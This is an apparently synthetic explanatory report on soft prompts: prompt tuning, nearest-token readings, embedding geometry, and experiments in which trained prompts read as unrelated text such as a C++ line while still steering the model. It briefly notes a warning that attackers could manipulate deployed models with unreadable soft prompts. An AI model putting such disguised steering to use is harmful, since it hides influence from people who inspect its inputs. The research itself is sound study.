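# Soft prompts: learned input vectors that match no word yet steer language models

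## How a prompt can consist of vectors instead of words

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model receives in place of written instructions. A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. People usually steer it by putting a request or a few worked examples before the text they want it to handle, and the model first converts each piece of that writing into a vector. A soft prompt supplies the vectors directly. An optimization procedure chooses them, so they need not match the vector of any word.

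Soft prompts began as a way to adapt a large model to a task with few resources. They also raise the more theoretical question of whether the input an optimizer finds, when it can choose any vectors, shows how the model represents the task or only how much space there is between the vectors for words. Telling these apart requires knowing how the input works and what it means for a vector to match no word.

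### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The number of tokens in the vocabulary, V, is 50,257 for GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each token has an arbitrary number, so tokens with consecutive numbers may be unrelated.

The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix E, a table with V rows and d columns. The row for a token is that token's embedding, a vector of d numbers. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768, so its table holds about 38.6 million numbers. Mistral 7B, a later open model, has fewer tokens (32,016) but longer vectors (4,096 numbers each). The model learns the table along with its other weights during its original training.

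*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) writes the lookup as a matrix multiplication. Each token is a row of V numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. A prompt of L tokens is then an L × V matrix, and multiplying it by E gives an L × d matrix whose rows are copies of rows of E. Such a prompt is called a hard prompt. A soft prompt is also an L × d matrix, but its rows can be any vectors.

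The rest of the network can process such rows because its layers multiply, add and rescale vectors, and those operations work on any real numbers. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) describes a language model as a lookup defined on a finite set of tokens, followed by a continuous function defined on the whole vector space. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that a network that receives arbitrary vectors still produces a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities may not be sensible, because a model trained only on text has only received rows of E as input, and nothing in its training specifies what it should do with other vectors.

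### Finding the vectors by gradient descent

Prompt tuning means training a soft prompt and nothing else. Let M be the model, D a collection of pairs (x, y) of an input text and the wanted answer, and p a soft prompt of L vectors. Write p + x for the prompt followed by the embeddings of x. Prompt tuning looks for

p* = the p in R^(L×d) that minimizes the average of loss(M(p + x), y) over the pairs in D.

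The weights of M stay fixed throughout, so M is called frozen. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that M gives to the right answer. For example, the loss is 1.61 if that probability is 0.2 and 0.69 if it is 0.5.

The same formula describes the search for the best hard prompt if every row of p must be a row of E. That restriction makes the search much harder, because there are about 10^94 hard prompts of 20 tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary, and one can't be changed gradually into another. A gradient shows how to adjust each number in a vector, but the adjusted vector may not match any token. Without the restriction, the problem is smooth but has no single solution. Khashabi and colleagues note that different random starts end in different prompts.

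Every hard prompt is also a point in R^(L×d), so the best soft prompt can never have a higher training loss than the best hard prompt of the same length. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) calls continuous embeddings strictly more expressive than real words in this sense. This doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the best soft prompt, or that any advantage will carry over to new examples, although Genewein and colleagues did find soft prompts that beat every token string of equal length.

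*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced this form of prompt tuning. By default, it used prompts of 100 vectors with T5, a family of Google models. Lester and colleagues tried starting the vectors as random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, as the embeddings of common tokens, and as the embeddings of the task's answer labels. Starting from the labels worked best in smaller models, but the choice made no difference in the largest one.

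A step begins with a batch of 32 examples. The model looks up the tokens of each example in E, and the same 100 prompt vectors go in front, so that an input of 60 tokens becomes a matrix of 160 rows. The frozen network processes this matrix and assigns a probability to the correct answer, which gives the loss. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss through all the layers and computes how the loss would change with each number in the prompt. It passes through the weights on the way but leaves them alone. Finally the optimizer changes the prompt, in the simplest version by the rule

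p ← p − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to p),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Lester and colleagues set it to 0.3, used an optimizer that rescales the gradient first, and repeated the step 30,000 times.

Nothing in this training loop favors vectors that resemble token embeddings. A vector that starts at a token's embedding will normally move away at the first update, and it will return only if later updates for the task happen to move it back.

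Five vectors for the largest T5 contain 20,480 numbers, while the model itself has 11 billion weights. The method has changed little since. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, train 20 vectors for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, minimize essentially the same loss on a model of 20 billion parameters, using 256 vectors of 2,880 numbers each, or 737,280 in all. They put the vectors inside the system message, the block of standing instructions that opens a chat, instead of at the very front.

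### Prefix-tuning and weight training

Li and Liang had published a similar method, prefix-tuning, a few months before Lester and colleagues published prompt tuning. All these models are transformers, which pass the vector at each position through a stack of layers. Prompt tuning learns only the input vectors, and the frozen model computes everything in the layers above. Prefix-tuning learns the prompt's vectors at every layer instead of having the model compute them.

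Li and Liang tested how much it helps to learn vectors at every layer, as prefix-tuning does, instead of only at the input. They used GPT-2 to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, which they scored by overlap with human-written descriptions (the BLEU score, out of 100). Prefix-tuning scored 69.7. Ten learned vectors at the input alone scored 62.2, and twenty did no better. They concluded that tuning only the input layer is not expressive enough. Lester and colleagues, however, found that input vectors alone could match full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, in a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, though they fell short in smaller ones. Size is probably the main reason for the difference, since Li and Liang's GPT-2 models had well under a billion parameters, but the tasks and architectures also differed.

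In this report, "soft prompt" means only learned input vectors, because a vector's resemblance to a token has a direct meaning only at the input.

Both methods leave the model's weights frozen. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, while lighter methods insert small trainable modules between the layers or add small corrections to the weight matrices. These all change the function the network computes. Lester and colleagues stress that prompt tuning keeps the function the same and gives it a new input. Removing the vectors restores the original model exactly. Any behavior a soft prompt produces is therefore one the frozen weights could already produce given some input. This is a weaker claim than saying the model had already learned the behavior, because the required input may be one that no text could supply.

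### Reading a vector as its nearest token

The obvious way to find out what a learned vector means is to look for the token closest to it. This is nearest-token projection, and it needs a measure of closeness. Three are in common use. For a learned vector v and a token embedding e:

- the dot product v·e, the sum of the products of matching entries, where higher is closer;
- the cosine, v·e divided by the lengths of both vectors, which depends only on the angle between them;
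- the Euclidean distance, the length of v − e, where lower is closer.

They can disagree, even in two dimensions. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 3), and training produces v = (2, 0.5).

| Measure | v against A | v against B | v reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 7.5 | B |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 0.86 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 1.12 | 2.69 | A |

B has the larger dot product with v because it is longer, about 4.2 units against 1 for A. This rule even matches A's own embedding to B, since A's dot product is 1 with itself and 3 with B. Cosine and Euclidean distance can also disagree. If we add a token C = (8, 2), which points in exactly the same direction as v, the cosine rule picks C because its cosine with v is 1. The Euclidean rule still picks A because C is 6.2 units from v.

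The three rules can pick different tokens because token embeddings vary in length. If all the embeddings had the same length, the last term in the identity ‖v − e‖² = ‖v‖² − 2 v·e + ‖e‖² would be a constant, and all three rules would pick the same token.

Papers on soft prompts use different measures to find the token closest to a learned vector. Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity. Khashabi and colleagues used the dot product, although their training penalty for straying from a chosen text is a squared Euclidean distance. One argument for the dot product is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix E at its output, where it scores each candidate next token by dot product. However, it computes those scores from the last layer's output, while a soft prompt enters at the first layer.

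Whatever the measure, projection always returns the nearest token, even when every token is far away, and the output looks the same whether that token is near or far. Kongsomjit and colleagues say such readings are often misleading, and Khashabi and colleagues showed that training can make a soft prompt's nearest tokens spell out almost any chosen text.

### Three senses of "off the vocabulary"

People sometimes say that the learned vectors in a soft prompt lie "off the vocabulary manifold". A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of a sphere does. A vocabulary is a finite set of separate points (50,257 for GPT-2), so the phrase makes sense only if those points lie along a smooth surface of lower dimension than the space around them.

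Robinson and colleagues tested this idea on four open models. On a smooth surface of dimension k, the number of tokens within a small radius r of a given token should grow like r^k, so plotting the logarithm of that number against the logarithm of r should give a straight line with slope k. A sudden change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface. They found significant changes at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 40 in Mistral 7B, 33 in Llemma 7B and 54 in Pythia 6.9B. Those are few tokens out of tens of thousands, but a manifold must be smooth at every point. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens, from below 20 to above 500 in GPT-2. The results don't rule out a smooth surface, because one that curves very sharply near those tokens would also fail the test. Even so, it is safer to say that token embeddings occupy a region than a manifold.

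"Off the vocabulary" can then mean three different things.

An **off-vocabulary vector** is an input vector that equals no token's embedding. Practically every trained soft prompt consists of such vectors, because token embeddings are a finite set of points in a continuous space, and training is very unlikely to land exactly on one. An off-vocabulary vector can still be very close to a token's embedding. In one of the six models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the trained vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the embeddings of the tokens they started from. Off-vocabulary vectors can also be ordinary inputs, since models that handle images take in patches of a picture as vectors that belong to no token. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that when the query leaves out the name of the object to find, the vectors closest to the trained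 soft prompt are image patches showing that object.

In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) claimed that soft prompts lie far from the region that token embeddings occupy, and argued that comparing them directly with natural language may therefore mislead. The distance depends on the measure and on what one compares with. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a research post on Google's Gemma 3 4B, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.09 between a trained vector and its nearest tokens. A random vector in 2,500 dimensions would have about the same similarity to the closest of 250,000 randomly oriented tokens. Those sizes are close to Gemma's, so the nearest token here is about as informative as a random match.

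A vector can also move far from its starting token and still be closer to it than to any other token. In the other five models of Zhang and colleagues, the median cosine between a vector and its starting token was 0.25 to 0.34, an angle of 70 to 75 degrees. Yet across all six models, 84 to 100% of the vectors still had the starting token as their nearest. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are almost at right angles to each other, so a vector can move far from one token without getting closer to any other.

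**The vector produces off-manifold activations deeper in the model.** Activations are the model's internal states as it processes an input, and off-manifold ones are unlike those that natural text produces. "Manifold" is used loosely here too. This sense concerns a different space, and testing it requires running the model. The Gemma post tests it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations on ordinary text from a few active features. A state that it rebuilds badly is probably unusual.

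A four-vector prompt that imitated the instruction "Be concise" was placed in front of the user's message, as is standard. Its rebuilding error at layer 17 was about 50 times the baseline, which came from random tokens, so the lack of grammar alone can't explain the gap. When training instead put the vectors inside short sentence frames such as "Be ___", the error fell close to the baseline, and the prompt imitated the instruction at least as well. A prompt for answering in Spanish was much less unusual even with the standard placement. These results come from one small model and a handful of prompts, and rebuilding error is an indirect measure, but they suggest that vectors matching no word don't always produce off-manifold activations, and that the effect depends on how training places the vectors and on what they are for.

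## Measurements of where learned vectors lie

Measuring where a soft prompt lies requires only its vectors and the embedding matrix. The two earliest accounts seem to disagree. Lester and colleagues looked up the five tokens nearest to each learned vector in T5 and found tight groups of related words, such as *entirely*, *completely*, *totally* and *altogether*. Random vectors from the embedding space had no such groups, so they concluded that prompt tuning learns "word-like" representations. Two years later, Bailey and colleagues claimed that soft prompts lie in a region of their own. They also warned that an attacker might use a soft prompt to manipulate a deployed model, since nobody can read one.

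Both accounts can be true of the same vectors, because a vector's nearest tokens may still be far away.

### Angles in six trained prompts

Zhang and colleagues recorded the token nearest each vector, and the angle between the vector and its starting token, in prompts of 256 vectors for six models. Only GPT-OSS's vectors kept almost exactly the direction of their starting tokens. In the other five models (Poro, MiMo, Nemotron, Mellum and AReaL-8B), the median cosine of this angle fell to between 0.25 and 0.34, although the starting token usually stayed nearest.

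The cosine between a vector and a token's embedding is easier to judge once squared. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the embedding, and the rest is at right angles to it. A cosine of 0.3 means a share of 9%, and the range in the five models corresponds to 6 to 12%.

The cosine also indicates how much training may have added. If a vector keeps its starting embedding in full and training adds a change at right angles to it, its cosine with that embedding falls to 0.3 when the change is 3.2 times as long as the embedding.

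Zhang and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the 256 changes in each prompt, roughly the number of independent directions they cover. It would be 1 if all the changes lay along one line, and 256 if they were equally long and all at right angles. The six prompts had effective ranks of 44 to 157, lower than those of shuffled changes or Gaussian noise. So the vectors didn't just drift independently, and training probably pushed many of them in partly the same directions. The calculation uses only the vectors, so it can't show how those directions affect the model.

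### The best match that chance provides

In thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is much larger than is usual for unrelated directions. Let u be a random direction in d dimensions and t the direction of one token. If we turn the axes so that t is the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of u. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical cosine is about 1/√d.

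The nearest token has a higher cosine because it is the best of many tries. The chance that one token's cosine exceeds x is at most about e^(−dx²/2), so the expected number of tokens above x, out of V, is at most about V × e^(−dx²/2). That number reaches 1 at

x = √(2 ln V / d).

The cosine between a random direction and its nearest token will rarely be much above this level. The table gives the formula's value for three of the models Robinson and colleagues studied and for Gemma 3 4B.

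| Model | Tokens (V) | Dimensions (d) | Typical cosine, 1/√d | Chance level for the nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 50,257 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.168 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.073 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.071 |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 262,000 | 2,560 | 0.020 | 0.099 |

The formula slightly overestimates the best cosine. For Gemma, a fuller calculation that assumes independent directions puts the typical best cosine at about 0.09, with about seven tokens above 0.08. This is consistent with *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, where the top tokens listed for the conciseness prompt were "London" and one word each in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with scores close to 0.08.

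Real token embeddings are unevenly spread, but this can't raise the chance level for a uniformly random direction, because the expected count is the sum of the tokens' separate chances, however the tokens are arranged. Learned vectors may not be uniformly random, though. If they and the tokens all lay within the same 400 dimensions, the d in the formula would be 400, and the chance level for Gemma's vocabulary would rise from 0.10 to 0.25. A cosine at the low end of Zhang and colleagues' range would then be unremarkable. Chance still couldn't explain why the nearest token is so often the starting one, since a vector unrelated to its start would almost never be closest to that token out of tens of thousands.

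### Why the starting word stays nearest

A vector can move far from a token's embedding and still be closer to it, by cosine, than to any other token's. For example, a vector might start at the embedding of one token, which has length 1, in a space of 4,096 dimensions with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. If training adds a change of length 3.2 in a direction unrelated to any token, the vector's cosine with the starting token falls to 0.3. A synonym whose cosine with the starting token is 0.6 then has a cosine of about 0.18 with the vector, give or take 0.02, and the closest unrelated token reaches about 0.07.

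The starting token is still the nearest to the learned vector, followed by its synonyms, even though the vector is more than 70 degrees away from it. An unrelated token would be equally near only if the change to the vector were about 14 times as long as the original embedding.

The tight groups that Lester and colleagues found could arise in the same way, even if the change had nothing to do with words. Their comparison with random vectors doesn't rule this out, because those vectors didn't start at a token. But the starting point can't explain everything they saw, because prompts that started from random numbers also ended with the task's answer labels among their neighbors, often near several vectors. In prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the neighbors often included *science*, *technology* and *engineering*, and about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. Training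 apparently moved some of these vectors toward relevant words.

There is less sign of this in the six newer prompts, where at most 16% of the vectors ended with a different nearest token. If the changes' shared directions had pointed strongly at particular words, those words would probably have replaced more of the starting tokens as the nearest tokens.

### The uneven cloud of token embeddings

Real tokens are also far from one another, so a learned vector's distance from the vocabulary should be compared with the distances between real tokens. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) provides such a comparison. Africa and Holmes added a new word to a frozen model and trained its vector to stand for an unwanted trait, such as giving reckless advice about sports. They later fine-tuned the model with this word as a label for the trait, then removed the word so that users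 couldn't type it to bring the trait back. The vector started as a copy of the embedding of "thing", and training penalized lengths above the median for token embeddings.

In Qwen and Gemma models the vector ended far from "thing", though "thing" was still its nearest token. In an OLMo model it stayed at a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80, despite the same start and recipe. Africa and Holmes then sampled 5,000 real tokens and measured how close each was to its own nearest neighbor:

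- In Gemma, the trained vectors for different traits were farther from the vocabulary than 66 to 78% of the sampled tokens were from their neighbors.
- In Qwen the share ranged from 19 to 97%.
- In OLMo the trained vectors were closer to a token than 94 to 98% of the sampled tokens were.

Many of these learned vectors were therefore no more remote than many ordinary tokens. However, they are not typical soft prompts, because training penalized length and most of the training examples used the new word inside a sentence.

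The same distance can also mean different things in different parts of the cloud of token vectors. For each token, Robinson and colleagues estimated how many dimensions its neighbors fill at short range and at longer range. The medians were 389 and 14 in GPT-2, and 48 and 6 in Mistral 7B. Llemma 7B has the same tokens as Mistral, yet its short-range median was 4,096, the full dimension of its space. A few tokens in each model also failed a test that is looser than the one for a manifold and allows the dimension to fall with distance but not rise. Robinson and colleagues warn that distances measured along such a space may not match differences in meaning.

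The positions of some tokens are also partly arbitrary. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou, 2025) tracked the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B through the models' original training. Their arrangement soon correlated strongly with measures of meaning and grammar. Frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of" reached their final positions first, while rarer words kept some trace of their random starting values. So if the token nearest to a learned vector is rare, that token's position may reflect little of its meaning.

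Embeddings also differ in length. *Traveling Words* (2023) examined a model with 768 numbers per embedding and found an average length of 3.96. Common words such as "for" and "in" had the shortest embeddings, and odd strings such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate" had the longest. Projection by dot product favors long embeddings, so it will tend to pick strings like these. Some of the gibberish in published readings of soft prompts may come from this projection method rather than from the learned vectors.

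### How the starting point affects the result

In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024) trained 20 vectors for LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on tasks that included SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They drew the starting vectors from several distributions, including one of small independent random numbers, a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the token embeddings, and one meant to avoid the densest part of the cloud of token embeddings.

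The starting distribution strongly affected where the vectors ended. Vectors drawn from a standard narrow distribution stayed near where they began, and some that started far from the model's usual inputs remained far away. The learning rate also influenced whether vectors ended inside or outside the cloud of token embeddings. The prompts still performed equally well, but those that started far away took longer to train. There seem to be many good prompts, and gradient descent finds one fairly near where it starts.

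The evidence for these positions is two-dimensional plots, which can make distant points look close. The attempt to avoid the dense region is also a weak test, because its formula puts the starting vectors only about 2% farther from the center than ordinary draws from the fitted Gaussian, measured relative to the Gaussian's spread in the model's 2,048 dimensions.

With very little data, the start can affect quality too. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* trained a few vectors per domain on ten images each, so that a frozen vision-language model would find objects in pictures. It compared several starts on nine datasets:

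| Start | Average detection score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Embedding of a single space | 12.4 |
| Random numbers | 9.9 |
| Embeddings of the word "detect" | 9.6 |
| Embeddings of the class names | 9.0 |
| No soft prompt | 8.9 |
| Mean of all token embeddings | 7.5 |

Starting from the mean gave the lowest validation loss on every dataset but the worst average score. The comparison used single runs, and scores in this setting varied by 20 to 28% between random seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

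### The shape of a prompt during training

*Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a prompt's vectors move relative to each other, using persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points. The method links any two points closer than a threshold, which is gradually raised from zero. At first every point is a separate component. As the threshold rises, components merge, and loops form and later fill in. The range of thresholds over which a component or loop exists is its lifespan.

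Huang and colleagues trained prompts on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The number of loops fell during training while the number of components stayed constant. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the average lifespan of components and −0.32 with the number of loops. They conclude that effective prompts become more stable and compact.

The definitions suggest a different reading of the component results. Every vector begins as its own component, so the number of components equals the number of vectors and can't change. A component's lifespan ends when it joins another, so a longer average lifespan means wider gaps between neighboring vectors. Huang and colleagues started the vectors close together, and training probably spread them out, which would fit the slight fall in density they report. If the compared prompts were trained for different lengths of time, both the gaps and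 the accuracy would grow with training, even if the gaps had no effect on accuracy. Huang and colleagues do provide some evidence of an effect, as they report faster training and higher accuracy after adding terms to the loss that control the vectors' spacing.

All these measures stay the same if the whole prompt shifts or rotates as a block, so they can't show where it lies relative to the vocabulary.

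### What position leaves open about function

A vector's position may be a poor guide to its effect, as the results for GPT-OSS show. Its vectors typically turned by less than 3 degrees during training, so they point in almost the same direction as the vectors of ordinary tokens. Yet the trained prompt closes 86.8% of the gap between the model's predictions and those of the model it imitates, while the starting vectors close 2%. Either a very small turn is enough to produce this effect, or the vectors changed in length. Zhang and colleagues report only directions, so we can't tell which from their figures.

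The length of a learned vector can matter by itself, and cosine similarity does not measure it. *Nemesis* (2024) changed the lengths of learned vectors in vision-language models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. Shortening certain vectors occasionally improved performance, while lengthening them tended to reduce it.

Distance from the vocabulary is also a poor guide to whether a vector puts the network in an unusual state. Africa and Holmes compared the internal state produced by their new word with those produced by about 1,040 typed system prompts. They divided the new word's distance from the closest prompt state by the typical distance between neighboring prompt states, so an ordinary prompt scores about 1. On the frozen models, the new word scored 3.5 in Qwen, 0.8 in Gemma and 1.3 in OLMo. Gemma's vector had moved far from "thing", but the state it produced was ordinary.

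After fine-tuning with the word as a label, OLMo had the most isolated state, at 22.4, although its vector had stayed closest to "thing". Africa and Holmes also tried a random vector farther from the vocabulary than any trained one, and it produced a state at the edge of the ordinary ones. They found no link between a vector's distance from the vocabulary and how isolated its state was, though with only three models they could have missed a weak one.

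Replacing a learned vector with its nearest token and rerunning the task tests more directly whether the token captures what the vector does. *Your Model Already Knows* reports that most of the improvement survives when each learned vector is replaced by the nearest text token or image patch, which is evidence that nearest neighbors are sometimes informative. But the paper also reports that the nearest text token is usually the space from which training started, and that a space leaves the prompt's meaning unchanged. Replacing the vectors with spaces should therefore remove most of the improvement. These results are consistent only if the nearest text token was something other than a space in the cases where the improvement survived, or if image patches account for most of the surviving improvement.

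## Soft prompts trained to read as unrelated text

Replacing learned vectors with their nearest tokens tests a reading after training. Khashabi and colleagues instead chose the reading first, usually a sentence unrelated to the task, and then looked for a soft prompt that worked well for the task and still read as that sentence. They usually found one, and used the term "waywardness" for the mismatch between what a soft prompt does and what its nearest tokens spell out.

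### The hypothesis and the penalty

As before, M is the frozen model, D the dataset and p* the best soft prompt of length L. Let read(p) be the text that nearest-token projection gives for a soft prompt p. The hypothesis is that for all M, D and L there is a small number Δ such that, for any text t of L tokens, some soft prompt p satisfies both

|loss(p) − loss(p*)| < Δ on the test examples, and read(p) = t.

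Δ may depend on the model, the task and the length, but not on the text. The same small loss of quality has to cover every text, including instructions for a different or even contradictory task. The hypothesis sets no upper limit on Δ. There are only finitely many texts of L tokens, so some Δ will always work as long as each text has at least one soft prompt that reads as that text. The interesting question is therefore how large Δ is in practice.

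To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss′(p) = loss(p) + γ × ‖p − E(t)‖² / L,

where E(t) is the matrix of the target text's embeddings. The penalty is γ times the average squared distance between each learned vector and the token it should read as. With γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning, and a very large γ pins the vectors to the text. Most of the experiments use γ = 0.01, which is a fairly loose constraint. If every vector sits at a distance of 1 from its token, the penalty adds 0.01 to the loss, and the model can earn that back by raising the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.91.

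The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification datasets. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks, from a collection called Natural-Instructions, and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large body of text for training language models. Khashabi and colleagues trained three prompts, each with a different random seed, for every pairing of dataset and target text, or 930 prompts in total. For comparison, they also trained unconstrained prompts of the same lengths. They scored each prompt's reading by its word overlap with the target text (an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra words), ignoring punctuation, articles and word endings.

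### Results on five datasets

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Accuracy, unconstrained (%) | Accuracy with the penalty (%) | Overlap with target text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | Which of five ratings fits a film review | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AGNews | Which of four topics a news item has | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
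| Subj | Whether a sentence is subjective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC | Which of six kinds of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

An overlap of 94% generally means that one word is wrong. On four of the datasets, the prompts reached that level and lost between 0.5 and 1.3 points of accuracy. TREC was the outlier, perhaps because effective prompts for it are hard to learn at all.

These numbers fall a little short of the hypothesis, which requires an exact reading for every text. They are averages, so they may include a few texts for which the search failed. But the inexact readings seem to come partly from the choice of γ. When Khashabi and colleagues increased γ from 0 to 0.03 on SST-2 and AGNews, overlap rose and accuracy fell. They could bring the overlap close to 100% while losing less than 1% of the accuracy.

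One of the SST-5 prompts reads, token for token, as a line of C++ code. The line begins `int clamp(int val, int min_val, int max_val)` and defines a function that forces a number into a given range. With this prompt, GPT-2 picks the right one of five ratings for a film review 50.5% of the time, about as often as with the average unconstrained prompt. Of two other prompts aimed at the same line, one has the word "terrible" in place of a comma, and its accuracy is 52.0%. In the other, "This" also appears before the closing bracket, and accuracy is 53.3%.

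The unintended words in these prompts often suit the task. A prompt trained to read as a sentence about "passive sheep" came out with "terrible sheep" instead, and "terrible" is a natural word for a bad film. In prompts for AGNews, the unintended words included "Category" and "Messi", a footballer's name. Even under the penalty, some vectors moved toward relevant words, much as Lester and colleagues had found answer labels among the neighbors of their learned vectors. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common this is.

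In every dataset, accuracy also fell further when the target was an instruction for another task than when it was a random sentence. The average loss was 1.7 points for instructions and 0.5 for random sentences. One possible reason is that a soft prompt close to an instruction has to overcome that instruction's own effect on the model. Another is that the prompts trained toward instructions stayed closer to their targets, since their overlap was slightly higher in four of the five datasets.

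These results don't include GPT-2's accuracy with each target text as an ordinary prompt. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the performance comes from the learned shift away from the text and how much GPT-2 would have achieved with the text alone.

### The effects of prompt length and model size

Very short prompts were hard to disguise. On AGNews, the overlap stayed below 60% with target texts of four tokens. With 14 tokens or more, it was close to 100%, with little loss of accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that a very short prompt isn't expressive enough to both match the target text and perform the task.

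A geometric argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose a task requires a total change S to the prompt, measured as a sum of squared distances, and the prompt's L vectors share it equally. Each vector then moves a distance of √(S/L). Each vector in a 4-vector prompt therefore moves 3.7 times as far as one in a 56-vector prompt, so it is more likely to end up nearer to some other token.

Larger models lost less accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with the 30 random sentences on all four sizes of GPT-2, choosing γ to keep the overlap above 98%. Accuracy fell by 1.2% in the smallest model (124 million parameters), by 0.5 to 0.7% in the two middle ones, and by 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). They take this as evidence that waywardness grows with depth. However, the larger models also use wider vectors, with up to 1,600 numbers instead of 768, which gives the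 training more dimensions to search. The difference between the smallest and largest models is also only about one percentage point, measured on one dataset.

### Whether a true description helps

Khashabi and colleagues concluded that training a soft prompt to read as a true description of its task gave no advantage over training it to read as unrelated text. They wrote five true descriptions for each dataset and used them as targets. The average gap to the unconstrained prompts was 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the unrelated texts, and they describe both as about 1.5. If a soft prompt's nearest tokens reflected its function, the true descriptions should have produced the smaller gap.

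The two averages are in different units. The reported accuracies show that the first is in percentage points and the second is a percentage of the unconstrained accuracy. In points, the unrelated texts lowered accuracy by 1.1 on average, slightly less than the true descriptions did. Most of that difference comes from Subj, where the true descriptions lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Without Subj, the average drops are 1.0 points for the true descriptions and 1.1 for the unrelated texts.

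Comparing the true descriptions with the instructions for other tasks may be fairer, since both are instructions. Their losses are 1.6 and 1.7 points, respectively. A true description doesn't compete with the task, so the similar losses count against the idea that a soft prompt near an instruction loses accuracy because it has to overcome a competing request.

The conclusion that true descriptions don't help seems right for γ = 0.01, but the test is weak. The constraint is so loose that even making the prompt read as a line of code barely hurts performance, so a good description could improve it by a point or two at most. A stronger test would raise γ until unrelated texts began to fail, then check whether true descriptions still worked. With γ high enough, the soft prompt becomes the text itself, and the test just compares a relevant written prompt with an irrelevant one.

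Even a written prompt can help a model without having anything to do with the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for such prompts in *Spurious Prompts*. They had a language model propose personas, rituals and styles, rejected any prompt that contained words from a list of task-related terms, and used the best of the rest to generate new variants. On the largest model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for prompts from PromptWizard, which optimizes a prompt for each benchmark. On the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, they scored 42.7%, slightly below the 43.8% for a standard request to reason step by step.

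A word filter may let some relevant text through, and the prompts still told the model to answer the question directly. But the results suggest that a prompt's topic can be a poor guide to its effect even when the prompt consists of real words. If so, off-vocabulary vectors may explain less of why true descriptions failed to help than they first seem to.

### Why many prompts share one reading

Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness in two steps. The first is that every token has a region of space around it in which vectors read as that token. If closeness means Euclidean distance, these regions are called Voronoi cells. Each cell has some volume because, if a token's embedding e is a distance r from the nearest other token, any vector within r/2 of e is more than r/2 away from every other token and so reads as e.

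Requiring a soft prompt to read as a certain sentence therefore still leaves a great deal of freedom. A prompt of 14 vectors for GPT-2 Large contains 17,920 numbers. This requirement limits how far those numbers can move, but each can still vary.

This proof doesn't cover the experiment, because Khashabi and colleagues use the dot product to read their prompts as words, and the dot product isn't a distance. Their paper lists non-metric measures among the edge cases where the result may fail. It adds a second proposition about a projection rule drawn at random from all possible ones, but that doesn't show what happens under one particular rule.

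Under the dot product, some tokens may have no region. Suppose a token's embedding e is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, with positive weights that add up to 1. Then for any vector v, v·e is the same weighted average of those tokens' dot products with v. An average can't exceed its largest term, so some other token always scores at least as high. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proved a version of this for the output layer of language models: a word whose embedding lies in the interior of the cloud of embeddings can never be the model's top prediction.

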